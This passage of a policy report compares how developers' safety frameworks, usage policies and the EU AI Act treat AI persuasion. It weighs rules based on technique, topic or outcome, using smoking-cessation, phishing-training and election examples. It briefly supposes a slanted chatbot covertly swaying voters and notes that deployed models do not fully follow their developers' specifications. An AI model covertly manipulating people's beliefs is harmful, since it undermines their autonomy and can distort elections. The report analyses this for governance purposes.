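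The field evidence partly supports OpenAI's position. A campaign's impact depends heavily on its audience, which no test before release can measure. But monitoring can detect harm only after it has begun, and a company can't monitor copies of an open model running on other people's computers. Monitoring is also a weak protection if the company itself is responsible for the slant.

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company presented this as an application of its research on how manipulation works. Its experiments give the threshold some empirical basis, although the odds ratio it reports has limits.

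Anthropic left persuasion out of the thresholds in its October 2024 safety policy because it thought the capability wasn't well enough understood, but as a signatory of the EU code it now has to assess harmful manipulation. It also tests whether its models can run influence campaigns. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its model Claude, which says Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. This rule is close to the distinction philosophers draw between persuasion and trickery, and it applies to ordinary conversations as well as to catastrophic risks.

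### What customers may do

Risk frameworks apply to the developer and usage policies to its customers. The usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit fraud and other harmful deception. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 also bars political campaigning and lobbying, whereas Anthropic relaxed a similar rule in September 2025 to allow more political writing. Anthropic still prohibits voter targeting and deception about elections.

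OpenAI's 2025 policy bars tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy required a qualified person to review medical guidance to consumers but exempted general wellness advice, such as advice on sleep and exercise. A chatbot that helps people quit smoking may give both kinds of advice, since helping a smoker plan for a stressful day looks like wellness advice, while telling her which strength of patch to use looks like medical advice. A health service with its own clinicians can meet these requirements more easily than a small charity can.

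Consent matters more in some of these rules than in others. A user can ask Claude for a one-sided essay because she knows it will be one-sided, and a smoker can ask a chatbot to argue against her excuses for smoking. But a ban on campaigning applies even if a voter visits a candidate's website and asks its clearly labelled chatbot to argue for the candidate.

Models also don't follow their developers' rules perfectly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that the models in use don't yet fully match it. A fraudster who breaks a usage policy risks losing an account, which is easy to replace.

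### By technique, topic or outcome

These laws and policies distinguish acceptable from unacceptable persuasion in three main ways, each with different drawbacks if it is the only test.

| Prohibit persuasion by | Beneficial use it could block | Harm it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Technique, such as deception or subliminal messages | Fake phishing emails that train staff to spot real ones | Accurate diet advice that drives someone into an eating disorder |
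| Topic, such as politics | A health charity's campaign for a smoking ban | A hidden sales pitch for nicotine pouches |
| Outcome, such as significant harm | Sound vaccine advice, if a rare side effect follows | A covert campaign that affects each voter very slightly |

A rule about techniques comes closest to what most people mean by manipulation, and it doesn't restrict honest counsellors. But it is hard to apply. Nearly all chatbot replies contain some persuasive technique, so the rule has to specify which ones are bad, and even trained researchers find it hard to spot paltering (misleading people with true statements). Without an exception for consent, the rule would also prohibit subliminal lessons that a language learner had chosen.

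Topics are the easiest to check, because software can usually detect whether a conversation is about an election. But a lie about a candidate and a correction of that lie fall under the same topic. A broad ban on political persuasion could stop a chatbot from debunking a conspiracy theory about an assassination, and vaccination is political enough in some countries that a cautious company might extend the ban to it. The ban would have little effect on fraudsters, since they sell investments and miracle cures.

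An outcome rule judges persuasion by what matters most to the people affected, and it lets a clinic use whatever method works. But it would also excuse the frightening counsellor if the smoker quit, and it gives developers little guidance before release, when nobody knows the outcome. Judging outcomes one person at a time also misses harms that appear only in the total. A slanted chatbot could decide a close election even though few of the voters it swayed could show an injury.

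Article 5(1)(a) combines two of these tests and bans a system only if it fails both. This protects nearly every beneficial use, including the subliminal quitting chatbot, but it does not ban lies told for a person's own good or covert political persuasion with no identifiable victim. Banning systems that fail either test would catch more of these cases, but it would also ban the phishing exercise and put honest health advice at legal risk whenever it turned out badly.

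An exception for informed consent would solve part of that problem. Staff can agree in advance to occasional fake emails, and a smoker can agree to blunt reminders about her health as long as she can turn them off. The exception wouldn't help a covert campaign, which depends on people not knowing about it. It also wouldn't cover unrequested messages to parents about vaccines, so a health agency would have to rely on being accurate, identifying itself and stopping when parents decline.
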